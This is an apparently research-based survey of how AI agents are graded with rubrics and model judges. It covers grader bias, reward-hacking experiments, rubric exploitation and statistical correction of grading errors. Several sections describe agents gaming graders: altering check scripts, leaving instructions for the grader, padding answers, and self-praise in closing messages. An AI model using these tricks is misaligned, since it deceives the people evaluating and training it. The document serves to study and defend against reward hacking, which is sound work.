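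Singh and colleagues, who work at Google, chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as their grader so that it would not favour Gemini. They report no sign that it favoured OpenAI either, citing the fact that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they tested. This is weak evidence, since a neutral grader might have scored GPT-6 Astra even lower.

Heiner and colleagues argue more carefully about sudo L7, which an OpenAI model also grades. The three highest-scoring models are all from Anthropic, so any preference for OpenAI's models did not determine the top three places. It could still affect the order just below them, where GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are within three points of one another.

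Evaluators need expert labels on work from several model families to separate favouritism from difficulty. They can use these labels to check whether the grader's false passes are more common on its own family's work than on other families' work of similar quality. Even without favouritism, test results from one agent's work may not hold for another's. When Peng and colleagues ranked their 18 judges separately for each of the four models that produced the coding trajectories, the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.89.

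### Matters of taste

Some judgments have no agreed answer to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such judgment, which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

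Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussing the proposals in pairs, they agreed with researchers from the other pair 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only for revised judgments that researchers had reported strong confidence in. Baig and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the combination of discussion and the confidence filter, but the filter seems to have been essential.

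The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and the benchmark limits how often any proposal appears. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues randomly drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the original rater. Agreement was 77% overall and 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

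The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Fable 5's score dropped to 48% at the lowest reasoning effort setting.

Two faults help explain the low scores. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up as its overall score, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question.

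One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough basis for their judgments. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. The ten-minute estimate matches the schedule in the paper. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more, or disagreed for better reasons.

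Models with more general ability don't seem to agree more with these ten researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general benchmarks for agents when Baig and colleagues ran their tests, but both scored near chance on TASTE.

Rubrics for ordinary work can contain questions of the same kind. Two sales managers applying the criterion "The summary highlights the most important trend" might choose different trends from the same workbook. As with disputed designs, the rubric's author would need to be more specific, in this case by naming the trend the manager cares about.

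## How can an agent earn a high grade without doing the work?

Most of the agreement rates in the last section come from work that nobody had tuned to the grader. A grader that does well on such work may still give high marks to an agent that has found a way around the task. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a route that does not achieve what the evaluators wanted to measure. In the sales job, an agent could do it in three ways:

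- It could interfere with the grading, for example by altering the script that checks the annual total.
- It could exploit a gap in the rubric, such as the lack of a criterion against charting the north's missing August sales as zero.
- It could write in a way the judge overrates. A closing message that lists everything the agent has "verified" may persuade the judge to pass criteria that the files do not meet.

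An agent can pick up the second and third habits without planning to cheat, because they scored well during training.

### Protecting the grading environment

In sudo L7, the grader works in the container that the agent has just been using, so an agent could try to tamper with the evidence, the grader or the grade. Heiner and colleagues describe these protections:

| Protection | What it guards against |
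|---|---|
| The agent and the grader can connect only to the services that run their models | Looking up a solution or getting outside help |
| The agent sees the code only as it stood at the start, and the rubric arrives after the agent has stopped | Reading the answer or the criteria |
| Test results go to the grader as evidence, alongside the agent's changes | Altering the tests |
| Software stops leftover processes before grading, after the automatic checks and when the grader finishes | Changing files or results after the agent's turn |
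| The grader ignores instructions left in the workspace | Giving the grader orders |
| The software takes the grade from the grader's own output, not from a file | Forging a grade |
| Tamper flags record suspicious changes to the system in every attempt | Interference that the other measures miss |

An agent can score much higher if it sees the rubric before it does the work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer medical questions and a panel of three stronger models score the answers. The model earned 25% of the available points without the criteria in its instructions and 75% with them, with no further training. Its answers did cover more of the criteria, but graders could no longer tell from the score whether the model would have thought of those points itself.

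Treating test results as evidence helps guard against faulty tests. It also keeps a doctored test suite from deciding the grade by itself, although the grader still has to notice the change. Heiner and colleagues publish no figures on how often the tamper flags appeared or how well the protections withstand a determined attempt to get past them.

MKA's fresh container removes some of these risks, but the agent's files can still contain text addressed to the grader, so the grader also needs protection against such text.

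### How training raises the wrong part of the score

Isolating the grader does not block the other two routes, in which the grader works as designed but gives the agent's work too high a mark. Training on rubric scores makes this more likely.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common training method in which the model writes several answers to the same request and a judge scores each one against a rubric. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The model can learn what earns a high score without ever seeing the rubric, so hiding the rubric doesn't protect a training run the way it protects an evaluation.

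Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is whatever the judge consistently rewards apart from quality, such as length or a confident tone. Noise is the part of the score that varies from one reading to the next. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 to the score of any report that contains self-praise, and a model writes four reports on the sales figures. The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out noise.

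| Report | True quality | Bias | Judge's score | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B, with self-praise | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| D, with self-praise | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

Training makes reports like B more likely and reports like C less likely, although C is better. It does not reinforce A, the best report. Noise raises some scores and lowers others, so it largely cancels out over thousands of comparisons, but bias shifts scores in the same direction every time. As self-praise becomes more common, the average score rises even if the reports get no better. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a period in which average bias rises while average quality stays flat or falls.

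A gap in the rubric has a similar effect. If no criterion penalises irrelevant material, adding it doesn't lower the model's grade, and any sentence that happens to satisfy a criterion raises it.

### An experiment with planted biases

The true quality of an answer is usually unknown, so a rising score could mean better work or more bias. Wang and colleagues addressed this by adding a known bias to the grading. One model judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second added 0.5 whenever it found one particular habit. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total score and tracked the two parts separately.

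The researchers tried four habits: using certain words, closing with friendly phrases, praising the answer, and following a fixed layout. They trained the model with each habit on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one about health, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its start to when the bonus was pulling the total away from the rubric score and the habit had become common among top-scoring answers.

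| Training tasks | Planted preference | Hacking began at step | Score on a related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | (untrained model) | – | 31.7 |
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | (untrained model) | – | 42.8 |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 |
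| Health | Friendly closing | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

All six hacked models did worse than the model trained without a planted bias. Two of the health models still slightly beat the untrained model, so a model can learn something useful from a biased score while also learning to exploit it. Self-praise took longest to appear and hurt performance most on both sets of tasks.

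Wang and colleagues think the timing depends on whether a habit already accompanies good work. They measured this over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the habit in successful answers / odds of the habit in unsuccessful answers

For friendly closings on health questions, the ratio was 1.02, so successful and unsuccessful answers used them about equally. For self-praise it was 0.57, which means it was more common in unsuccessful answers. A model that is learning to answer well will tend to drop such a habit, so it takes longer to learn that the judge rewards it. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from six runs.

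After that, habits seemed to spread faster when the model could produce them more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout 66% of the time and each of the other habits at least 95% of the time. The layout was also the slowest to spread. A more capable model might therefore exploit a complicated bias faster, though the study did not test a more capable model.

Another benchmark graded by a model may not reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares chat answers, the self-praising model from the instruction tasks scored 10.5 and the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happens to give higher scores to the same habits.

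The planted bonus was large and deliberately simple, whereas real judges have many weaker biases at once. When the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, the habits with lower odds ratios still took longer to appear. The "clean" score also came from a model, so it only approximates true quality.

### Judge error or missing criteria?

When a score rises but the work doesn't improve, the judge may be misapplying the rubric, or the rubric may omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues use two comparisons to tell these apart. They first have a panel of stronger judges apply the same rubric to the same answers, to find the training judge's errors. They then have the panel compare answers with and without the rubric, to find what the rubric omits.

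The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model from 2024, in one set of runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 was not used in training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. They called these new credits and calculated:

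exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

Requiring all three to reject a credit keeps the estimate conservative.

| | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score (untrained model: 21.4) | peaked at 29.3, ended at 27.7 | peaked at 31.9, ended at 31.6 |
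| Change in overall quality judged without a rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality judged without a rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The last two rows use a seven-point scale. HealthBench is a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors. By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the model's apparent improvement was not real, according to the panel. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

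The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, the judge credited a compound criterion when the answer met only part of it. In the sales job, that would mean passing "gives the total and explains the August gap" when the agent gave only the total. In the second, the judge treated something the answer only implied as stated. In the third, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

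The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the share in each group was almost the same. Writing criteria that each check only one thing should reduce the first group, which made up 36% of the errors. The grading prompt already included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part was missing, so instructions alone weren't enough.

The second comparison used the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The panel compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions, and on 432 of them a majority had a clear preference both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 373 of those questions. Without it, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answer on 355, so the difference came from the rubric.

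About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the answers were judged without the rubric, their score for completeness rose by 1.07 points out of seven, but their scores fell by 0.85 for factual accuracy, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. An agent trained this way on the sales rubric might learn to attach twenty routine warnings to every workbook, including one about August that the manager would probably never read.

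The evidence for missing criteria has some weaknesses. The panel that judged without a rubric had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's style. No human judges made the same comparison. The stronger training judge still made errors, which may explain some of the remaining drop in quality.

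The HealthBench scores are suspect for the same reason. Mahmoud and colleagues use them to support their finding that the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. But when the panel judged answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, it rated the trained model's overall quality slightly lower than the untrained model's (4.41 against 4.64). Even with a rubric written by doctors, a model can score higher by covering more points while its answers get slightly worse.

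### Rubrics that demand an unsupported answer

A generated rubric can also contain a criterion that only a dishonest answer can satisfy. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 169 tasks that have no honest answer of the kind the user wants. In one task, the user asks for a single definitive probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, based only on the supplied documents. The documents report no prevention trials and contain no such probability.

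Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial existed. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents don't support any figure scored 36. The fault was in the rubric, which the judge applied correctly.

In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric. Opus 5 then checks the designed answer against a hidden certificate, which lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. The rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer violates the certificate and scores at least as well as the honest one.

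The rubrics of eleven models were exploitable on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on the model. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed them, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics written directly from the certificates were never exploited on those 45 tasks, but this result is partly circular because the final check uses the same certificates.

A crude rubric that asked for a decisive, well-cited answer was exploitable on 64% of the hard tasks. Seven of the eleven models did worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a specific criterion, such as "state the threshold", which unsupported claim to make. Criteria should be specific, as is usually advised, but the evidence must also support any value they contain.

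The researchers then added an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming. On the hard tasks, the exploitation rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. With so few tasks, only Sonnet 5's drop was clearly larger than chance would produce, and even that becomes doubtful after correcting for the three comparisons. The instruction may help, but many rubrics could still be exploited.

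In all these tests, the attacker could read the rubric and was trying to beat it. In a smaller test with no attacker, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard tasks, and the researchers selected the answer with the highest rubric score for each task. The selected answer was honest for all 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer, and the other five tasks had none. Selecting by rubric therefore picked a dishonest answer 28% of the time, while selecting at random would have picked one 44% of the time.

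The same kind of rubric can therefore be useful for choosing among ordinary answers but unsafe as an optimization target. Choosing among five answers per task is very mild optimization, though. A training run makes far more comparisons and changes the model after each batch.

### Stronger judges and mixed panels

Replacing the weak judge with a stronger one was the most effective remedy in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. It cut the exploitation rate in medicine from as much as 65% to about 20%, and more than halved the loss in overall quality. But the stronger judge could not make up for the missing penalties for errors and padding, and it still accepted some criteria that all three panel judges rejected.

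A stronger judge can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using macro F1, which weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored 80. By this test, it matched the experts as well as the panel members did, so the panel may be wrong when it rejects something that judge accepted.

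GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, only a few points behind the panel, but its verdicts proved unreliable in training. The experts had labelled ordinary answers by older models, while training steered the new model towards the kinds of answer that GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepts. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how accurately it will grade a model trained on its scores.

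Qin and colleagues found even larger disagreements between capable judges. They kept the same 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, the same attacks and the same scores, and changed only the model that checked the attacks against the certificates. The share of exploited rubrics was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two flagged every attack that Opus 5 flagged, and many more. Opus 5 may have missed violations, but a later audit found mistakes in some of the prepared honest answers, so we can't tell from this study which checker was most accurate.

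Using a panel of judges from several companies should make it harder for a model to exploit biases peculiar to one judge, but none of the three training studies in this section tested this by training a model against a panel. A panel would probably be only a partial fix. Each member of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched the other members' verdicts on 95% to 97% of criteria, so they would seldom have corrected one another, and a vote would not remove a bias that all three shared. A panel also does nothing about missing criteria, as the comparison with and without the rubric showed.

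Cost is another obstacle, since a training run has to grade every answer at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used its stronger judge only for periodic checks because that judge cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

### Criteria against self-praise

Some developers add criteria that penalise known tricks. Mahmoud and colleagues describe earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to persuade the judge, and the researchers added criteria to penalise this. For the sales job, a criterion might read "Every check reported in the closing message appears in the run log."

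This addresses a real problem, given how much damage self-praise did in Wang and colleagues' runs. But it covers only tricks that somebody has already noticed. In the same experiments, the model also learned to exploit favoured words, friendly closings and a fixed layout, none of which a rule about self-praise would catch. Such a rule would also miss the unsupported 0.0% for ivermectin, which contains no self-praise. The judge that applies the new criterion may also have the weakness that the criterion is meant to correct.

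Criteria that penalise broader faults, such as false claims or irrelevant material, would come closer to filling the gap in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics. They are harder to judge because the grader has to check whether a statement is true, not just whether it is present. Searching for bad answers that pass, as in RubricArmor, could suggest which penalties to add. Mahmoud and colleagues list such penalties as a next step but did not test them.

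### Dropping part of the rubric at random

At each training step, Rubric Dropout removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the usual weighted score from those that remain. The judge and the criteria themselves don't change.

Grading for the sales job might use the annual total, the chart's title and the August warning at one step, and the subtotals, the formulas and the chart's legibility at a later one. All the answers in a group are graded on the same criteria so that their grades can be compared. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

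The idea is that a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer pays off every time. Suppose one answer leads its group by 5 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has a probability *f* of being dropped, then before any rescaling:

average lead = (1 − f) × Σ lead

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × Σ lead²

With half the criteria dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2.5 points. The variance of that lead is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 for the first answer and 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 for the second, so the answer that depends on one criterion gets a much less steady reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not proven that it explains their results.

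They trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to questions outside the training set. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. All rows except the first are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
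|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the stronger judge | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Late score from the stronger judge | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between the two judges' scores | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Criteria that only the training judge passed | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |
| Score on the training questions | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

A training score of 98 is very weak evidence of quality when a stronger judge gives the same model 28 on new questions. Some of that difference is due to harder questions, and some of the gap between the judges may exist only because one is stricter. Yang and colleagues therefore look at how the gap changes. A constant difference in strictness could not explain why, in the medical run with the full rubric, the gap grew from 29 to 44 points as the stronger judge's score peaked and then fell.

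Dropping criteria slowed the decline, most clearly in science, and barely lowered the training score. The medical gains are less certain. With a 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the late score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored only 23.1. Nearly all the other results come from single runs, and most of the medical gains are no larger than the difference between those two runs.

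In medicine, dropping 20% to 50% of the rubric did at least as well as using all of it, but dropping 60% did slightly worse, perhaps because too little remained. A method called POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed, scored 27.0, below the 28.2 for the unmodified rubric. Yang and colleagues suspect that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit. However, they tested a slightly simplified version, and the difference in scores is small.

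Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because an agent can still earn credit for the same trick when only one copy is dropped. If two criteria cover the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so both disappear 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain comes from the medical setting, which they ran twice, and in the earlier pair of runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

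Dropout doesn't correct the judge's errors or fill gaps in the rubric. Even with half the criteria dropped, about 37% of all medical criteria and 30% of all science criteria passed with GPT-4o-mini but failed with the stronger judge. If the rubric has no criterion about false claims, no random selection from it will include one. Developers may also be reluctant to ignore a safety criterion for half of a training run. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting safety criteria from dropout but did not try it.

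### Stopping before the score stops meaning anything

The dropout results also suggest that saving the model at its peak score and stopping there is a simpler remedy. The science model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Using dropout and stopping at the peak would have been slightly better still, at 69.8.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising. Periodic checks by a stronger judge are one answer. Mahmoud and colleagues propose another that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and software measures how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

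gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model's default answers become more like those it would write if shown the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, this happened around the middle of training, but the training judge's score was still rising at the end.

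Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches the training logs for the start of hacking. It sees the requests, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bonus. Its best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined a fixed set of checkpoints one at a time, each missed three of the six. All four planted habits left visible traces in the text, so the agent might also miss a subtler one.

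Neither the stronger judge's rubric score nor the probability gap can reveal that the rubric is missing a criterion. In the medical run with the stronger judge, both kept improving until near the end, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric. To catch this problem, developers need to compare answers without the rubric periodically during training, preferably with people who know the subject and can identify the missing criteria.

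## How much do grading errors change scores and rankings?

A grader's mistakes change scores even when no agent is trying to exploit them. The effect is usually small and predictable when a score averages many criteria. It is larger when failing one criterion means failing the whole task, and it can reverse a ranking when the grader makes more mistakes about one agent's work than about another's.

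### From the true score to the observed one

Suppose an agent's work meets a share *p* of the criteria. The grader passes a share *a* of the unmet criteria by mistake, and fails a share *b* of the met ones by mistake. The score it reports is then:

observed score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The first term counts the met criteria that the grader passes, and the second counts the unmet ones that slip through. When Singh and colleagues compared the MKA grader with experts, *a* was 7.1% and *b* was 2.1%. With those rates:

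| True score | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25.3% |
| 60% | 61.6% |
| 77% | 77% |
| 90% | 88.8% |

Grading errors make weak agents look better than they are and very strong ones look slightly worse. The gap between any two agents shrinks to (1 − a − b) of its true size, a loss of about 9%. This factor equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so a grader with a balanced accuracy of 95% shrinks every gap by 10%, and one with 80% shrinks every gap by 40%.

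The ShellBench judge makes more mistakes. In a blind comparison with human graders on 278 verdicts, Koc and colleagues found that the judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people marked as failed and failed 16 of the 202 that people marked as met. At those error rates, measured gaps between agents in the share of criteria met would be 24% smaller than the true gaps. The rates are rough because the researchers chose the sample partly based on the judge's verdicts, which can distort both rates.

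### Working backwards

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true score:

true score = (observed score − a) / (1 − a − b)

The formula comes from medicine. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the formula for correcting it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to model judges.

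Edwards, Zivich and colleagues work through an example from East Africa in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 5.3% tested positive. The test detected 94.1% of true cases and correctly gave negative results for 96.9% of people without HIV. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, less than half the raw figure, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 people without HIV in the study that measured the test's accuracy. Evaluators of AI agents face the same problem if their experts have seen only a few pieces of failed work.

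For MKA, correcting for grading errors lowers Claude Fable 5.2's overall score only from 73.3% to 72.9%. If the error rates are at opposite ends of their confidence intervals, the corrected score could be as low as about 71% or as high as about 75%.

The formula fails if the grader is equally likely to pass met and unmet criteria, because the denominator is then zero and the observed score is the same whatever the true score is. It also needs error rates that hold for the work being graded. If an agent scored 5% on MKA, the formula would give a true score of −2%. Edwards and colleagues treat such impossible answers as a sign that the error rates don't fit the data.

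The most demanding condition is that, when evaluators compare agents, the same pair of error rates must hold for all of them. Even if it does, the correction can't change the agents' ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides the result by the same positive number. It can only fix the level of the scores and the size of the gaps between them.

### One wrong verdict can fail a perfect deliverable

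Under all-or-nothing scoring, a perfect deliverable passes only if the grader gets every verdict right. If its errors are independent, the probability of that with *n* criteria is:

(1 − b)ⁿ

The table applies this to four rubric lengths, using the false-fail rates from MKA and ShellBench. Other benchmarks' real error rates may differ. One of the four lengths comes from *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), which asks agents 70 questions about professional workbooks and passes an answer only if it meets every criterion.

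| Rubric | Criteria that must pass | Perfect work that passes, b = 2.1% | Perfect work that passes, b = 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| sudo L7 | 6 | 88% | 61% |
| ShellBench | 8 | 84% | 52% |
| *GDP.xlsx* | 11 | 79% | 40% |
| MKA, if it used this rule | 71 | 22% | 0.3% |

False passes offset only a little of this, because a flawed deliverable passes only if the grader misses every flaw and makes no false fails. At MKA's error rates, work that misses one of eight criteria would pass about 6% of the time. Strict scores therefore tend to be too low, especially for strong agents. An agent whose work was perfect on 60% of MKA's tasks would pass only about 13% of them, and a true lead of 20 points over a rival would shrink to about four. These distortions are a good reason for Singh and colleagues not to publish a strict score.

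### Errors that come in clusters

ShellBench's own results cast doubt on the assumption that the judge's errors are independent. If its false fails were independent and occurred at a rate of 7.9%, an agent that did every task perfectly would pass fewer than 60% of attempts, even counting the ten tasks that scripts grade. But GPT-6.2 Astra passed 66.4% at its highest effort setting, so either the errors cluster or they are less common than the sample suggested.

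Grading errors plausibly bunch on particular deliverables. A grader that reads a workbook without its computed values might wrongly fail dozens of criteria at once, then make no mistakes on the next deliverable. If MKA's false fails (2.1%) all fell on one deliverable in ten, 90% of perfect deliverables would get a perfect grade, compared with 22% if the errors were independent. In a weighted average, bunching leaves the expected score unchanged but makes the score on any one task less reliable.

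Errors can also coincide across judges, which limits what a panel can do. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.45, 32 judges are worth 2.1 independent votes, and adding more judges could never raise that above 2.3. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports similar measurements. On three sets of questions about how sentences relate to each other, its 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. Choosing the right models helped more than adding models. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate but more distinctive ones slightly raised the panel's accuracy. These were short classification questions, so the numbers for graders of agents' work could be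 quite different.

### Errors that favour one agent

Suppose agent X meets 70% of the criteria and agent Y meets 68%. Y writes more confidently, and the grader mistakenly passes 15% of Y's unmet criteria but only 7.1% of X's. It also mistakenly fails 2.1% of the criteria each agent meets.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Observed score | 70.7% | 71.4% |
| Corrected with X's error rates for both | 70.0% | 70.8% |

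The order reverses, and the correction makes the wrong gap slightly wider.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much more extreme case with real models. Two judges graded two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on their answers to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
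|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's balanced accuracy was about 55% on Gemma's answers, barely better than chance, and 69% on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for the two models removed the confident wrong answer but left intervals more than 90 points wide, because the correction divides by a number close to zero.

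PPI++ starts from human labels instead. It takes the experts' average score on a labelled sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's average on all the work differs from its average on that sample:

estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all work − judge's average on the sample)

When the judge is uninformative, the weight λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the experts' labels. Here the estimate ranked the right agent first but overstated its lead. The method is also expensive because it needs new labels for every agent.

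These judges were far weaker than MKA's grader, so reversals this large should be rare with good judges. But grading errors could still decide close contests. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon on MKA by 1.4 points overall. A false-pass rate five points higher for Fable 5.2's work than for Gemini 4 Carbon's could produce that lead by itself. Singh and colleagues publish only pooled error rates, so nobody outside the project can rule this out.

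Simulations that add random errors miss this problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for chat models, flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations, and the ranking stayed almost the same, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. The paper acknowledges that this result doesn't rule out systematic bias.

Collecting more data doesn't remove a bias either. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), when a single judge did all the grading, the rate of ranking flips stayed at about 50% however many answers it graded. Three different models came first on one chat benchmark depending on which of five judges graded it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that changing the judge reordered a fifth to a quarter of the pairs of models on another chat benchmark, mostly in the middle of the ranking. Rerunning the same judge can also reorder two models that are nearly tied. One pair swapped places in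 4 of 10 identical reruns.

### Error from the choice of tasks

Even a perfect grader would leave some uncertainty, because a benchmark contains a limited number of tasks and an agent may get lucky on some of them. Heiner and colleagues estimate this sampling error for sudo L7, where every model makes three attempts at each of 60 tasks. The 95% interval extends this far on either side of a pass rate *p*:

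1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If all the tasks are equally hard for a model, its 180 attempts count separately and *n* is 180. If its three attempts at each task always end the same way, the repeats add no information and *n* is 60. At a pass rate of 50%, the interval therefore extends between 7.3 points (*n* = 180) and 12.7 points (*n* = 60) on either side of the score.

The top three models on the leaderboard are within 6.1 points of each other, so their order could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Fable 5.1 exceeds even the cautious interval for a difference between two models. Of the 171 possible pairs of models, 78 differ by more than that interval. Comparing models task by task could separate more pairs, since the same tasks are often hard for both models.

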